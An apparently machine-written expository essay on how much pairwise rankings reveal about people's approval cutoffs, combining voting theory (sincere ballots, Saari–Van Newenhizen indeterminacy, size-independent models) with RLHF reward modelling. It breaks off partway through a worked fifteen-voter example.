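# Recovering approval thresholds from ranked human feedback: what ordinal data can and cannot identify

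## Rankings, approval sets and reward scores

Ordinal data, meaning rankings and pairwise choices, record the order in which a person places some options but not how good any option is. Voting theorists, psychologists and economists have asked how much we can learn about absolute quality from such data. The question has come up again in machine learning because developers train language models partly on people's comparisons of answers.

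A nurse ranks five answers to a patient who asks, "Can I take ibuprofen for my back while I am on blood-pressure tablets?" Her ranking is A, B, C, D, E, best first. All five answers may be sound, with A first only because it adds the warning signs that should send the patient to a doctor. She would then let a patient read any of them. But if all five overlook the risk to the kidneys, A may come first because it is worded the least confidently, and she would withhold them all. The ranking is the same in both cases, so someone who has only the ranking cannot tell whether she would approve all five answers or none.

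A person's *approval set* is the set of options she judges acceptable, which is all five answers in the first case and none in the second. Her *cutoff* (or approval threshold) is the point on her scale of quality that separates acceptable options from unacceptable ones. Her *ballot size* is the number of options she approves. A ballot can be a ranking or an approval set, depending on what the organisers ask for, and a *profile* is the list of all voters' or raters' ballots.

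### Sincere approval ballots

A person's ranking limits which approval sets she can have if she votes sincerely. In *Approval Voting*, a 1978 article on elections in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, Brams and Fishburn call a ballot *sincere* if, whenever it includes a candidate, it also includes every candidate the voter likes better. For someone who prefers a to b to c to d, the ballot {a, b} is sincere, but {a, c} is not, because it includes c and leaves out b. A sincere voter therefore cuts her ranking at one point, approves everything above the cut and disapproves everything below it.

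Terzopoulou, Lang and Zwicker (2025), in *Approval compatible voting rules*, call a ranking and an approval set *compatible* when the approval set consists of the top *k* options in the ranking for some whole number *k*. Every approved option then ranks above every disapproved one. The definition does not specify *k*. Endriss points out in *Sincerity and Manipulation under Approval Voting* that a single preference order gives rise to several sincere ballots, including those that approve everybody or nobody. The nurse has six sincere ballots to choose from, with *k* running from 0 to 5.

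In an election, approving every candidate has the same effect on the result as approving none, because each candidate gains the same number of votes. Brams and Fishburn set both ballots aside when they work out which votes make sense. But when a rater judges medical answers, approving all of them and approving none are opposite verdicts, and arguably the two that matter most.

Voters can have good reasons to violate the sincerity assumption. Brams and Fishburn construct a case where a voter who prefers a to b to c to d probably does best by approving {a, c}. She expects either a and b or c and d to tie for first, and approving a and c breaks either tie in favor of the candidate she prefers. Raters of chatbot answers seldom have anything to gain by approving one answer and skipping another they prefer, so the assumption looks safer for them, though they may still violate it through carelessness.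 Terzopoulou and colleagues also think sincerity fits any reasonable account of what preferences are.

The word "sincere" has a second, narrower meaning. In Weber's article, also called *Approval Voting*, sincere voters approve every candidate they rate above the average for the field. This rule determines the cutoff, but applying it requires knowing how much the voter likes each candidate, which a ranking doesn't show.

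### Order, distance and a fixed point

Suppose a number represents how good the nurse thinks each of the five answers is, and she accepts any answer whose number is above 5. The first row below gives these numbers, and the other rows give the same numbers after some arithmetic.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own scale (cutoff at 5) | 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Squared | 81 | 49 | 36 | 9 | 1 |
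| Minus 8 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −5 | −7 |
| Minus 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −4 |

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which transformations, such as squaring, preserve the information they carry. On an ordinal scale, any transformation that preserves order is allowed. If the nurse has given only a ranking, the squared numbers represent it as well as the original numbers do. But squaring changes the relative sizes of the gaps. Her biggest gap was between C and D, and after squaring it is between A and B.

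On an interval scale, the distances between numbers are also meaningful. The gap between C and D is three times the gap between B and C, and it stays that way if we multiply every number by the same positive constant or add the same constant to each. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does both. Stevens wrote that the zero is "a matter of convention or convenience", so the third row represents the nurse's distances as accurately as the first. But anyone who took a positive number to mean "acceptable" would reject B and C, both of which she accepts.

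The signs in the last row are right. Both this row and the one above it subtract a constant, but here somebody had to know that the constant was 5. That is *absolute* information, meaning information about where an option stands relative to a fixed point rather than relative to the other options. Similarly, water freezes at 0 on a Celsius thermometer and 32 on a Fahrenheit one, and either thermometer will do if the reader knows where freezing is on its scale.

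(Stevens also had a stricter category, the ratio scale, whose zero means none of the quantity at all, as with length or weight. Acceptability doesn't need that much. One labelled point is enough.)

Stevens remarked that psychologists only occasionally worry about a true zero. They can compare test scores without defining zero intelligence. Many other uses of ordinal data don't need a zero either, but deciding whether to show a patient an answer does.

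### Identified, or merely short of data

Economists would first ask whether the nurse's cutoff of 5 is *identified* from her comparisons. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) defines a quantity as identified, roughly, if unlimited data of the type at hand, together with the model's assumptions, would determine it uniquely. If unlimited data would only narrow the range of possible values, the quantity is *partially identified*.

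This problem is separate from having too little data. Suppose that in the long run raters pick A over B 73 times in 100. The observed share will typically be off by about 14 percentage points after ten independent comparisons, and by about 1.4 after a thousand. More comparisons reduce this error, but they do not solve an identification problem. Manski (2024) takes the distinction from a 1949 paper by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, and notes in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can help. Lewbel puts identification before estimation because no estimator can converge on a true value that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine.

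The nurse's approval set is a small example of partial identification. Five answers allow 32 possible approval sets, counting the empty one. If she is sincere, her ranking rules out 26 of them and leaves six. If she then mentions that C is fine, three remain: A to C, A to D, or all five. Without the assumption of sincerity, her ranking rules out none of the 32 sets. Lewbel's survey gives the general rule that identification always needs a model, meaning some restriction on how the data came about.

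### From comparisons to a reward score

Ordinal data enter language models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, called a *reward model*, that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores.

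For the middle step, a rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes each record as a triple: the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. "Rejected" is an unfortunate word, because the rater has only ranked one response above the other and may have liked both or neither.

To get from choices to scores, developers need some assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If *r(x, y)* is the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, then the chance that a rater prefers the first response to the second is

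$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \;=\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,\,y_1)\, -\, r(x,\,y_2)\right)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give the first response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises that to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also inverts the formula, which is often more convenient, so that the difference in scores equals the logarithm of the odds that the first response wins.

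Training starts from a network that gives largely arbitrary scores and adjusts them to make the recorded choices more probable. For each pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 higher than the other, 0.69 if the two score the same, and 1.31 if the preferred response scores 1 lower. Summed over many thousands of pairs, this amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. The model receives no label for whether a response is good or bad in itself. Adding a constant, called an *offset*, to all the scores for a prompt therefore changes none of the predicted comparisons.

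### What the formula assumes

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many separate arguments that lead to this formula, so choosing it is hardly arbitrary, but it still requires strong assumptions.

The model gives each response a single score, which stays the same whatever response it is compared with, and predicts preferences from the scores alone. Preferences therefore can't be circular, and the differences between scores have to add up. If A beats B 88% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 95% of the time. Human raters do not reliably behave like this, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity among the model's limitations, along with the absence of ties. The absence of ties matters a good deal for acceptability, because a rater who thinks both responses are dangerous still has to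 pick one, and her choice is recorded like any other.

The usual fit also pools the raters. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the standard method treats disagreement between them as noise around one fixed preference function. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) reasonably calls it a strong assumption that a single reward underlies everyone's choices.

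The model is still useful despite this. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating it as a local approximation to a messier process, and describes its main benefit as the simple training objective it provides. But even if every assumption held exactly, the scores would give only distances, with no fixed point to measure from, as in the third row of the table.

### Why collect comparisons, and why want a pass mark

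Developers could ask raters for marks out of ten, but many prefer comparisons because they find them easier to collect and more reliable than absolute scores. According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, several widely used alignment methods are based on this view. An existing model of choice can also be applied directly to comparisons.

Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any order-preserving transformation of the true reward is good enough. This is correct for picking the better of two responses. It is also correct for *best-of-N*, where a system generates N responses and returns the one with the highest reward score, provided the system should always return a response.

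The best response is often not good enough. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, observe that on a hard prompt the best of N may be the least bad of N poor responses. A *false acceptance* occurs when a system passes an unacceptable response as acceptable. Their example is a customer-service chatbot, which should hand the conversation to a human agent when none of its candidate replies will satisfy the customer. To do that, it must compare the top score with a pass mark, and the nurse's five medical answers need the same check. Rho and Lee propose giving raters a *rejection option*, which lets them refuse every response shown. Economists call this an outside option and have long used it in studies of consumers who can choose to buy nothing.

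## What rankings leave open about approval

A sincere voter approves every option above some cutoff in her ranking and none below it. Her ranking therefore rules out most of the approval sets she could have, but because it doesn't show where the cutoff is, it never settles whether she approves any particular option.

### One person's ranking

Suppose a voter ranks *m* options without ties. An approval set is compatible with her ranking if it consists of her top *k* options for some *k* from 0 (she approves none) to *m* (she approves all). Each *k* gives a set of a different size, so the ranking is compatible with exactly *m* + 1 approval sets. This is why the nurse's five answers gave six sets.

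Without the ranking, there would be 2^*m* sets to consider. The ranking rules out a larger share of them as the list gets longer. With ten options, it leaves 11 sets out of 1,024, and with twenty, it leaves 21 out of more than a million. Her ballot size, the number of options she approves, would then identify which of the remaining sets is hers.

However, the approval sets compatible with the nurse's ranking always include the empty set and the full set, so the ranking alone cannot show whether she approves any particular option, even the one she ranks first. It restricts only which combinations of approvals are possible. The possible sets are nested, with {A} inside {A, B}, {A, B} inside {A, B, C}, and so on. If she approves C, she also approves A and B, and if she rejects C, she also rejects D and E. The ranking doesn't include her verdict on C, but asking her for it would settle three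 of the five answers either way.

Asking a rater to repeat her ranking doesn't help show which answers she approves of. If she ranks the same five answers every morning for a year and never changes her mind, each of the six approval sets that fit the first ranking also fits the other 364. Asking for the ten pairwise comparisons among the five answers can't rule out any of the six sets either, because her ranking already implies all ten choices.

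### A group's rankings

Each voter has her own cutoff, so *n* voters who rank *m* options allow (*m* + 1)^*n* approval profiles. Three nurses ranking five answers allow 216 profiles, and fifteen voters ranking three candidates allow just over a billion. Each additional voter adds a ranking but also an unknown cutoff, which multiplies the count by *m* + 1.

Usually people want to know the totals rather than every ballot. Compare two options, x and y. A voter who prefers x to y may approve both, neither, or x alone, but never y alone, so she adds either 0 or 1 to x's lead over y in approvals. A voter who prefers y adds either 0 or −1. If *p* voters prefer x and *q* prefer y, then

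$$-q \;\le\; (\text{approvals of } x) - (\text{approvals of } y) \;\le\; p$$

Every whole number in this range can occur, because each voter is free to put her cut between the two options or somewhere else.

The rankings thus show which option has at least as many approvals only if *p* or *q* is zero, that is, if everybody agrees. Suppose 999 of 1,000 raters prefer answer x to answer y. If each of the 999 approves both answers or neither, and the one dissenter approves only y, then y gets one more approval than x. This is very unlikely, but ruling it out requires an assumption about where raters put their cutoffs, which can't be inferred from the rankings.

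### Fifteen voters and three possible winners

The effect also occurs in less contrived groups. *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems* (Saari and Van Newenhizen, 1988) describes an election with fifteen voters and three candidates. Six voters have the ranking A≻C≻B, five have B≻C≻A and four have C≻B≻A.

If everybody votes only for a favourite, A wins with 6 votes against 5 for B and 4 for C. But nine of the fifteen voters prefer B to A, nine prefer C to A, and ten prefer C to B. C is therefore the *Condorcet winner*, the candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way majority vote. A is the Condorcet loser because it would lose to either rival.

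Now let each voter approve either her first choice or her first two. (Saari and Van Newenhizen, like Brams and Fishburn, leave out the ballot that approves all three.) Let *w*, *y* and *z* be the numbers of A≻C≻B, B≻C≻A and C≻B≻A voters who approve two candidates. The totals are

$$A = 6, \qquad B = 5 + z, \qquad C = 4 + w + y$$

A stays at 6 approvals because everyone who doesn't rank A first ranks A last. B can gain approvals only from the last group of voters, and C only from the other eleven.

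| Who approves a second choice | *w* | *y* | *z* | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Two C≻B≻A voters | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | B |
| Three A≻C≻B voters | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 7 | C |
| Everybody | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 15 | C |

Two of the fifteen voters can change the winner from A to B, and three can change it to C, by changing which candidates they approve but not how they rank them. A three-way tie at 6 approvals is also possible, with *z* = 1 and *w* + *y* = 2.

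Saari and Van Newenhizen write that any outcome is attainable here, which is true except for the order A, C, B. A's total is 6 and B's is at least 5, so no whole number lies between them for C's total. The error is harmless because all six orders are possible if we double every group. For example, when three of the voters who rank C second approve C and nobody else approves a second choice, the thirty voters give A 12 approvals, C 11 and B 10.

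Some possible outcomes can result from many more combinations of ballots than others. If each of the fifteen voters approves one or two candidates, there are 32,768 combinations. A wins alone in 12 of them, B in 1,892 and C in 27,769, and the rest are ties for first place. A wins alone only if all four C≻B≻A voters, and at least ten of the other eleven, approve only their favourite. We can't read these counts as probabilities without assuming that each voter is equally likely to approve one candidate or two, and the rankings don't show how many candidates each voter approves.

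We can infer even less about acceptability from the rankings than the example suggests, because it assumes that every voter approves at least one candidate and rejects at least one. If voters may also approve everyone or no one, A's total can be anything from 0 to 15. The rankings therefore provide even less information about whether most voters find the winner acceptable than about who wins.

### How general the example is

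Saari and Van Newenhizen call a voting system *multiple* if a voter can choose among two or more ways of turning her ranking into points. Approval voting is multiple because she can give one point to just her top candidate, to each of her top two, and so on. Cumulative voting, where she can give several votes to one candidate or spread them out, is also multiple, as are most systems that let her leave the lower part of her ranking blank. A system is *completely indeterminate* if some profile of rankings can lead to every possible strict order of the candidates, depending only on how the voters choose to turn their rankings into points. Their first theorem is that every multiple system with three or more candidates is completely indeterminate.

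The theorem has a short proof for approval voting. Suppose there is one voter for each possible ranking of *N* candidates. If everyone approves only their favourite, all the candidates tie. Each candidate is also second on (*N* − 1)! ballots, and any number of those voters can approve that candidate too without changing the other totals. With three candidates, each is second on two ballots. We can give A two extra approvals, B one and C none, so that A has 4, B has 3 and C has 2. Other choices give any other order. With more candidates, there are always enough second places to give one candidate *N* − 1 extra approvals, the next *N* − 2, and so on down to none. Saari and Van Newenhizen start from the same tie and use calculus to show, for multiple systems in general, that small changes in the voters' choices can push the totals into any order.

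An electorate with one voter for every ranking has no collective opinion, but approval voting can be just as indeterminate when a majority prefers one candidate in every pair. Another of their theorems shows that, however we choose the majority preference in each pair, there is a profile with exactly those majorities in which approval voting can put the candidates in any order. The same is true of every smaller group of three or more candidates. We can choose majorities that form a consistent ranking, with a Condorcet winner at the top. In the doubled election above, for example, majorities of 60% or more put C above B and B above A, yet all six approval orders can occur.

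Pairwise choice data estimate which answer in each pair most raters prefer. Even if raters compared every pair as many times as we liked, and the majorities formed a consistent ranking, the answers could still fall in any order by number of approvals.

Saari and Van Newenhizen consider profiles where plurality voting (one vote each, for a favourite) gives results that fit a single order however many candidates drop out. They admit that this requires far more agreement than real elections show. Some of these profiles still leave the approval result completely indeterminate.

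All of these theorems show that certain profiles exist, but in many other profiles the rankings constrain the approval totals more. If every voter has the ranking A≻B≻C, for example, A never gets fewer approvals than B, or B than C. Saari and Van Newenhizen show that each kind of example is surrounded by a region of profiles with the same property, so small changes in the shares of voters don't destroy it. Any standard continuous probability model gives this region a positive, though possibly tiny, probability.

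Suppose again that every voter approves one or two candidates, this time out of three. A candidate's approval total then lies between their number of first places and their number of first and second places combined. The three totals can vary independently, because each voter's optional second approval can go to only one candidate. If we ignore the restriction to whole numbers, every order of the totals is possible when each candidate has more first and second places combined than any rival has first places.

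In a large electorate with random rankings, each candidate has about a third of the first places and about two thirds of the first and second places combined, so the condition holds comfortably. It fails if, say, 60 of 100 voters rank A first and 50 rank C last. A can't fall below 60 approvals and C can't rise above 50, so A finishes ahead of C wherever the voters put their cutoffs. A strong favourite and a widely disliked rival can settle part of the order, but close three-way contests generally leave it open. (And if voters may approve everybody or nobody, even the strong favourite isn't safe: by the inequality above, only unanimity would do.)

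### Which options can win

Often only the winner matters. If the cutoffs can fall anywhere, an option x can win alone exactly when no single other option ranks above x on every ballot.

To see why, suppose first that some option y ranks above x on every ballot. Every sincere voter who approves x must also approve y. So y gets at least as many approvals as x, and x can't be the sole winner.

Now suppose there is no such y. Let every voter cut her ranking just below x, so that she approves x and everything she prefers to it. Then x has *n* approvals, one from each voter. Any other option y gets an approval only from voters who rank it above x, and at least one voter doesn't. So y has at most *n* − 1 approvals and x wins alone.

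The word "single" matters because voters may each prefer a different alternative to x. Suppose two voters have the rankings a≻x≻b and b≻x≻a. If both set their approval cutoff just below x, then x gets two approvals while a and b get one each.

This condition excludes very few options. Adding voters can't exclude more options, because a new voter can break a unanimous preference but not create one. In a large and varied group, almost any option that someone likes can be the most approved.

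### Limits on ballot size

The proof uses ballots that approve everything, because a voter who ranks x last has to approve the whole list to approve x. Brams and Sanver exclude such ballots in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting* (2005) and assume that everyone approves at least her favourite, so fewer candidates can win. In one of their examples, three voters have the ranking a≻b≻c≻d, two have b≻c≻a≻d and two have d≻b≻c≻a. Five voters rank d last and so can't approve it. Candidate d can't win, because it gets at most 2 approvals and a gets at least 3 from the voters who rank it first.

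With free cutoffs, d could win in two different ways. In both, the two voters who rank d first approve only d. If the other five approve every candidate, d has 7 approvals and each rival has 5. If the other five approve nobody, d has 2 and each rival has none. In an election, d wins by 2 either way. If a, b, c and d are medical answers, however, all seven raters think d is fit to show in the first case, while five of the seven would withhold every answer in the second.

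Brams and Sanver also work out exactly which candidates can win under their restrictions, counting ties for first place as wins. In their test for a candidate i, voters who rank i last approve only their favourite, and all other voters approve i and everyone they rank above i. No other sincere ballots are better for i. So i can't win if, for some rival j, more voters rank j first and i last than prefer i to j. A Condorcet winner always passes this test, and so does the winner of any *scoring rule*, a system that awards fixed points for each position in the ranking. Some candidates pass although no scoring rule would elect them. An analyst who has only rankings and reports the scoring-rule winner as the most approved candidate has therefore picked one of several possible results.

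Assuming that every voter approves the same number of candidates doesn't avoid the problem either. Brams and Sanver borrow an example with seventeen voters: six rank the candidates a≻b≻c, four b≻a≻c, four b≻c≻a and three c≻a≻b. Candidate a is the Condorcet winner. If everyone approves one candidate, b beats a by 8 approvals to 6. If everyone approves two, b wins again, by 14 to 13. But if only the seven voters who rank candidate a second approve two, and the rest approve one, a wins by 13 to 8. Someone who imputed a common ballot size of one or two would name b in both cases, and might be reassured that the choice of size made no difference.

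Ties are harder to handle than single winners. As Terzopoulou and colleagues recount, Barrot and co-authors (2013) started from known rankings and asked which candidates can win, alone or jointly, in some compatible approval profile. Possible sole winners are easy to find, because a candidate can win alone unless some rival is ranked ahead of it on every ballot. With ten options and 1,000 voters, checking this takes at most 90,000 comparisons, although there are 11^1000 compatible approval profiles.

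Barrot and co-authors showed that it is computationally hard to decide whether a given set of two or more candidates can be exactly the co-winners. Roughly, this means no known method stays fast on every case as the election grows. Cutting just below the chosen option no longer works, because several totals must be exactly equal while all the others stay lower, and a voter who approves the lower-ranked of two co-winners must also approve the higher-ranked one. Small elections are easy to decide. With the fifteen voters above, each approving one or two candidates, A and B share first place without C only if exactly one C≻B≻A voter approves B and at most one of the other eleven voters approves C.

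Barrot and co-authors also studied upper and lower limits on how many candidates a voter approves. Barrot's doctoral thesis, *Sur les aspects computationnels du vote par approbation* (2016), likewise treats elections with and without such limits as separate cases. The cases differ because an upper limit can stop a voter from approving candidates as far down as x, and a lower limit can force her to approve x's rivals. In the two-voter example, a limit of one approval each leaves x with no approvals. If the organisers require everyone to approve exactly *k* options, each ranking determines its approval set, but the approvals then add no information to the rankings. For example, a rater who must approve two answers out of five will approve two even if all five are bad.

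### A defect or a source of information?

Saari and Van Newenhizen had expected approval voting to improve on most other systems, but came to think that in some respects it was worse than plurality. An earlier version of their work, *The Case Against Bullet, Approval and Plurality Voting* (1985), called the results "stochastic" and the proposed cure "much worse than the disease". The published article replaced "stochastic" with "indeterminate" but still judged the problem serious enough to disqualify approval voting as a reform. They argue that because the voters' rankings stay fixed while the result changes, the changes reflect how people chose to have their ballots counted rather than what they think of the candidates. They view the Borda count more favorably. It is a scoring rule whose points fall by equal steps from first place to last, and in the fifteen-voter election it gives 34 points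 to C, 29 to B and 27 to A, regardless of where voters set their approval cutoffs.

Brams, Fishburn and Merrill replied in *The responsiveness of approval voting* (1988) that indeterminacy is a virtue. How much a voter likes each candidate can affect how many she approves, so approval ballots can carry information about the strength of her preferences, and they argue that this leads to better collective choices. They add that approval voting removes the incentive to misrepresent preferences, and cite data from a then-recent election as evidence that strategic voters can easily manipulate the Borda count.

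Saari and Van Newenhizen replied in *Is approval voting an ‘unmitigated evil’?* (1988). They complain that their critics never weigh the costs of approval voting against its benefits. They claim that the region of indeterminacy "includes most profiles", that minor changes in voters' decisions can change the result, and that a small maverick group could decide it. The claim about most profiles is believable for close three-candidate contests, given the condition worked out above.

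Neither side thinks that rankings determine approvals, and later work hasn't shown that they do. In *The basic approval voting game*, Laslier and Sanver (2010) survey game-theoretic results on approval voting and report that restricting voters to sincere and undominated ballots does not help predict who wins. (A ballot is undominated if no other ballot serves the voter at least as well whatever other voters do, and sometimes better.) Assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which voters respond optimally to one another, doesn't help either.

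The disagreement is about what an approval cutoff means. Suppose the six A≻C≻B voters in one electorate think C is nearly as good as A and approve both, while those in another think C is dreadful and approve only A. If nobody else approves a second choice, C wins the first election and A wins the second, although the rankings are the same. The Borda count elects C both times. Brams and his co-authors think approval voting should respond this way, because the voters' opinions of C differ. But if the voters in both electorates think equally well of C, and those in the second just happened to set a higher bar for approval, Saari and Van Newenhizen's complaint seems right, because the winner changed without any change in the voters' opinions of the candidates.

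Brams and Sanver take the first view further than the 1988 reply did. They argue that voters' judgements about who is acceptable should take precedence over the usual standards, such as electing the Condorcet winner, and they accept that approval voting will sometimes elect a Condorcet loser.

The two views lead to different advice for recovering approval from rankings. If a cutoff expresses a real judgement, each voter's ranking omits a fact about her, and reanalysing the rankings cannot recover it. Researchers have to ask her where she draws the line or make an assumption about it. If a cutoff is mostly a matter of mood or instructions, the problem is worse, because there may be no settled approval set to recover, and a cutoff measured today may not predict the same person's verdicts next week. Which view is closer to the truth depends on how stable people's cutoffs are, which is an empirical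 question.

Saari and Van Newenhizen's preference for a method with fixed points makes sense when a winner must be chosen, but not for the nurse, who has to decide whether a patient should see the winning answer at all. A Borda count produces a winner even when all five answers are dangerous.

Their warning about volatility, however, holds even if cutoffs are perfectly meaningful. Any estimate will misplace some cutoffs, and in the fifteen-voter election two misplaced cutoffs can produce the wrong winner. Such errors are usually less likely to change the answer to a question about a single option, since each misplaced cutoff changes an option's total by at most one. In the second row of the table, two extra approvals lift B from 5 to 7 and make B the winner, but 7 out of 15 is still short of a majority.

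## Assumptions that turn rankings into approval totals

Terzopoulou and colleagues prove that no rule for counting rankings is guaranteed to elect only approval winners, because the same rankings can go with different approval winners. To estimate approval totals from rankings alone, an analyst must therefore assume something about voters' approval cutoffs.

Analysts often assume an approval threshold without stating it, for example by counting everyone's top few choices as approvals or by reading the blank lines on a ballot as rejections.

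### The same number of approvals for everyone

The simplest shortcut is to assume that every rater approves their top *k* options, with the same *k* for all. In an example from Terzopoulou and colleagues, three raters would accept only answer x, while two others would accept both y and z, so x has 3 approvals and y and z have 2 each. An analyst who sees only the rankings and chooses *k* = 2 also gives x 3 approvals, since the other two raters rank it last. But y and z each get 2 approvals from those two raters and split 3 more from the raters who rank x first, so one of them gets at least 4 and x loses, however those three raters order y and z. Choosing *k* = 1 gives the right winner but credits y and z with 2 approvals between them instead of 4.

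Voters in real elections don't all approve the same number of candidates. *On the model dependence of majority preference relations* (Regenwetter, Grofman and Marley, 2002) tabulates approval ballots from three-candidate elections in professional societies. In one election at the Mathematical Association of America, 82% of the 4,040 voters approved one candidate and 12% approved two. In a presidential election at the Institute of Management Science, 45% approved one and 46% approved two. Assuming *k* = 1 works fairly well for the first electorate, but any single *k* would be wrong for more than half of the second.

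Some people may well vote by approving a fixed number, *k*, of their favourite candidates. Scheuerman and Venable (2020) call this "Take the X Best" and contrast it with "Complete", approving every candidate with positive utility. Their study had 104 paid participants vote in hypothetical elections. *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting* (Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues, 2020) reports another behavioural experiment, in which people voted truthfully in some situations but favoured the candidates they liked most in others. A value of *k* estimated in one setting may therefore fail in another, even for the same people.

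### Options left off the ballot

Many organisers collect only part of each ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues note that under the single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidates and passes their ballots on to the voters' next choices, voters are typically asked to rank only their top few candidates. Counting every listed candidate as approved and every unlisted one as disapproved would be an assumption about what these partial rankings mean.

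Suppose ten raters see four answers, A to D, on a form with room to rank only two. Six rank A first and B second, and four rank C first and B second. Counting each ranked answer as an approval gives B 10 approvals, A 6, C 4 and D none. But all ten raters would approve D if they thought all four answers were fine, and none would approve B if they thought all four were dangerous.

A long list can also lead to an overestimate of how many candidates a voter approves of. Under the single transferable vote, a voter who mainly wants to keep one candidate out has a reason to rank all the others, including some she would never approve of, because her ballot may transfer to them later.

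A truncated ranking leaves more approval sets open than a full one. If a sincere voter lists *k* of *m* options, she may approve only her top few, or none, which gives *k* possible sets with fewer than *k* options. She may also approve all *k* plus any combination of the unlisted options, including none, which gives another 2^(*m*−*k*). If the nurse lists only A and B out of five answers, ten sets remain, compared with six after a full ranking. The shortcut picks one of the ten. That would be reasonable if the instructions had told her to list exactly the answers she accepts, but then the organisers would have asked her for the cutoff.

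### Everything above average

The rule in Weber's article, where sincere voters approve every candidate they like better than the average for the field, has a better justification. Suppose a voter has no idea which two candidates might be close to a tie, so she treats every pair as equally likely. Her vote for candidate *i* matters if *i* is nearly tied with some other candidate *j*, and she then gains *u_i* − *u_j*, the difference in how much she values the two. Adding up over all *m* candidates gives

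$$\sum_{j}(u_i-u_j) \;=\; m\,(u_i-\bar u)$$

where *ū* is her average utility for the field. The sum is positive exactly when she likes *i* better than average.

Under this rule, voters with the same ranking can approve different numbers of candidates. One of Weber's example voters assigns utilities of 10, 9 and 0 to three candidates. Her average is 6.3, so she approves two. A voter with utilities of 10, 1 and 0 has the same ranking but an average of 3.7, so she approves one. If an analyst assumes equal gaps between neighbouring options, every voter approves the top half of her list, which is another fixed *k*.

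The rule works well as advice to voters. For three candidates, a large electorate and uniformly distributed utilities, Weber calculates that approval voting with this rule achieves 87.5% of the best possible improvement over choosing a winner at random, compared with 86.6% for the Borda count and 75% for plurality.

The rule is much worse as a measure of acceptability, because the average depends on which options are on the list. The nurse's scores of 9, 7, 6, 3 and 1 average 5.2, so the rule approves A, B and C, as her real cutoff of 5 does. Without D and E, the average rises to 7.3, and B and C fail although neither answer has changed. If the five answers had scored 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, all below her cutoff, the rule would still have approved the best two. The rule always approves at least one option and rejects at least one, unless the rater likes them all equally.

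People also may not do this calculation when they vote. *Sophisticated Approval Voting, Ignorance Priors, and Plurality Heuristics* models approval behaviour by combining a utility-maximising rule with simpler heuristics, including voting only for one's favourite.

### Ballot sizes that do not depend on the ranking

In 1996 Falmagne and Regenwetter proposed a more flexible assumption, the *size-independent model*. Regenwetter and Grofman (1998), in *Choosing subsets*, describe it with three random variables for a randomly chosen voter: her ranking, her ballot size *S*, and the set *V* she approves. Ballot sizes may vary from voter to voter, but their distribution doesn't depend on the ranking. The probability that she approves a particular set *X* is then

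$$P(V = X) \;=\; P(S = |X|)\,\times\,P(X \text{ fills the top } |X| \text{ places of her ranking})$$

If 30% of voters approve exactly two options, and 20% of voters rank A and B as their top two, in either order, then 6% cast the ballot {A, B}.

To get an option's approval total, consider the voters who approve exactly *s* options. They approve x if they rank it in place *s* or better. Because ballot size is independent of ranking, the share of them who do so is the same as in the whole electorate. Adding up over the possible sizes gives

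$$\text{approval share of } x \;=\; \sum_{s=1}^{m} P(S=s)\,P(\text{rank of } x \le s)$$

The same sum can be grouped by rank. A voter who puts x in place *r* approves it if her ballot size is at least *r*, so

$$\text{approval share of } x \;=\; \sum_{r=1}^{m} P(\text{rank of } x = r)\,P(S\ge r)$$

An option therefore earns *P(S ≥ 1)* points for each first place, *P(S ≥ 2)* for each second place, and so on. This is a scoring rule whose points depend on the distribution of ballot sizes. *Approval voting and positional voting methods* (Regenwetter and Tsetlin, 2004) shows that approval voting mimics some scoring rule whenever the model holds.

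If everyone approves only their top-ranked option, the scoring rule is plurality. If there are five options and ballots approving 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 of them are equally common, the points from first to last place are 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. These fall by equal steps, so the approval totals put the options in the same order as the Borda count. Ballots that approve nothing or everything don't affect the order, so with *m* options, only sizes 1 to *m* − 1 need to be equally common.

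Voters in the Institute of Management Science election split almost evenly, with 706 approving one candidate and 722 approving two. If we rescale the points so that a first place is worth 1 and a last place 0, a second place is worth about a half, as in the Borda count. In the Mathematical Association election, where 3,317 voters approved one candidate and 469 approved two, a second place is worth about an eighth.

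Assuming that raters are equally likely to approve any number of answers, from none to all, implies that the average rater approves half of what she sees. With five answers, one that everybody ranks first gets 83% approval and one that everybody ranks last gets 17%, whether the answers are all excellent or all dangerous. The assumption might produce a sensible order, but it can't show which answers are good enough.

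### The fifteen voters again

In the fifteen-voter election, six people have the ranking A≻C≻B, five B≻C≻A and four C≻B≻A. Suppose a share *p* of each group approves its top two candidates and everyone else approves only a favourite. A has 6 first places and no second places, B has 5 and 4, and C has 4 and 11. The expected totals are

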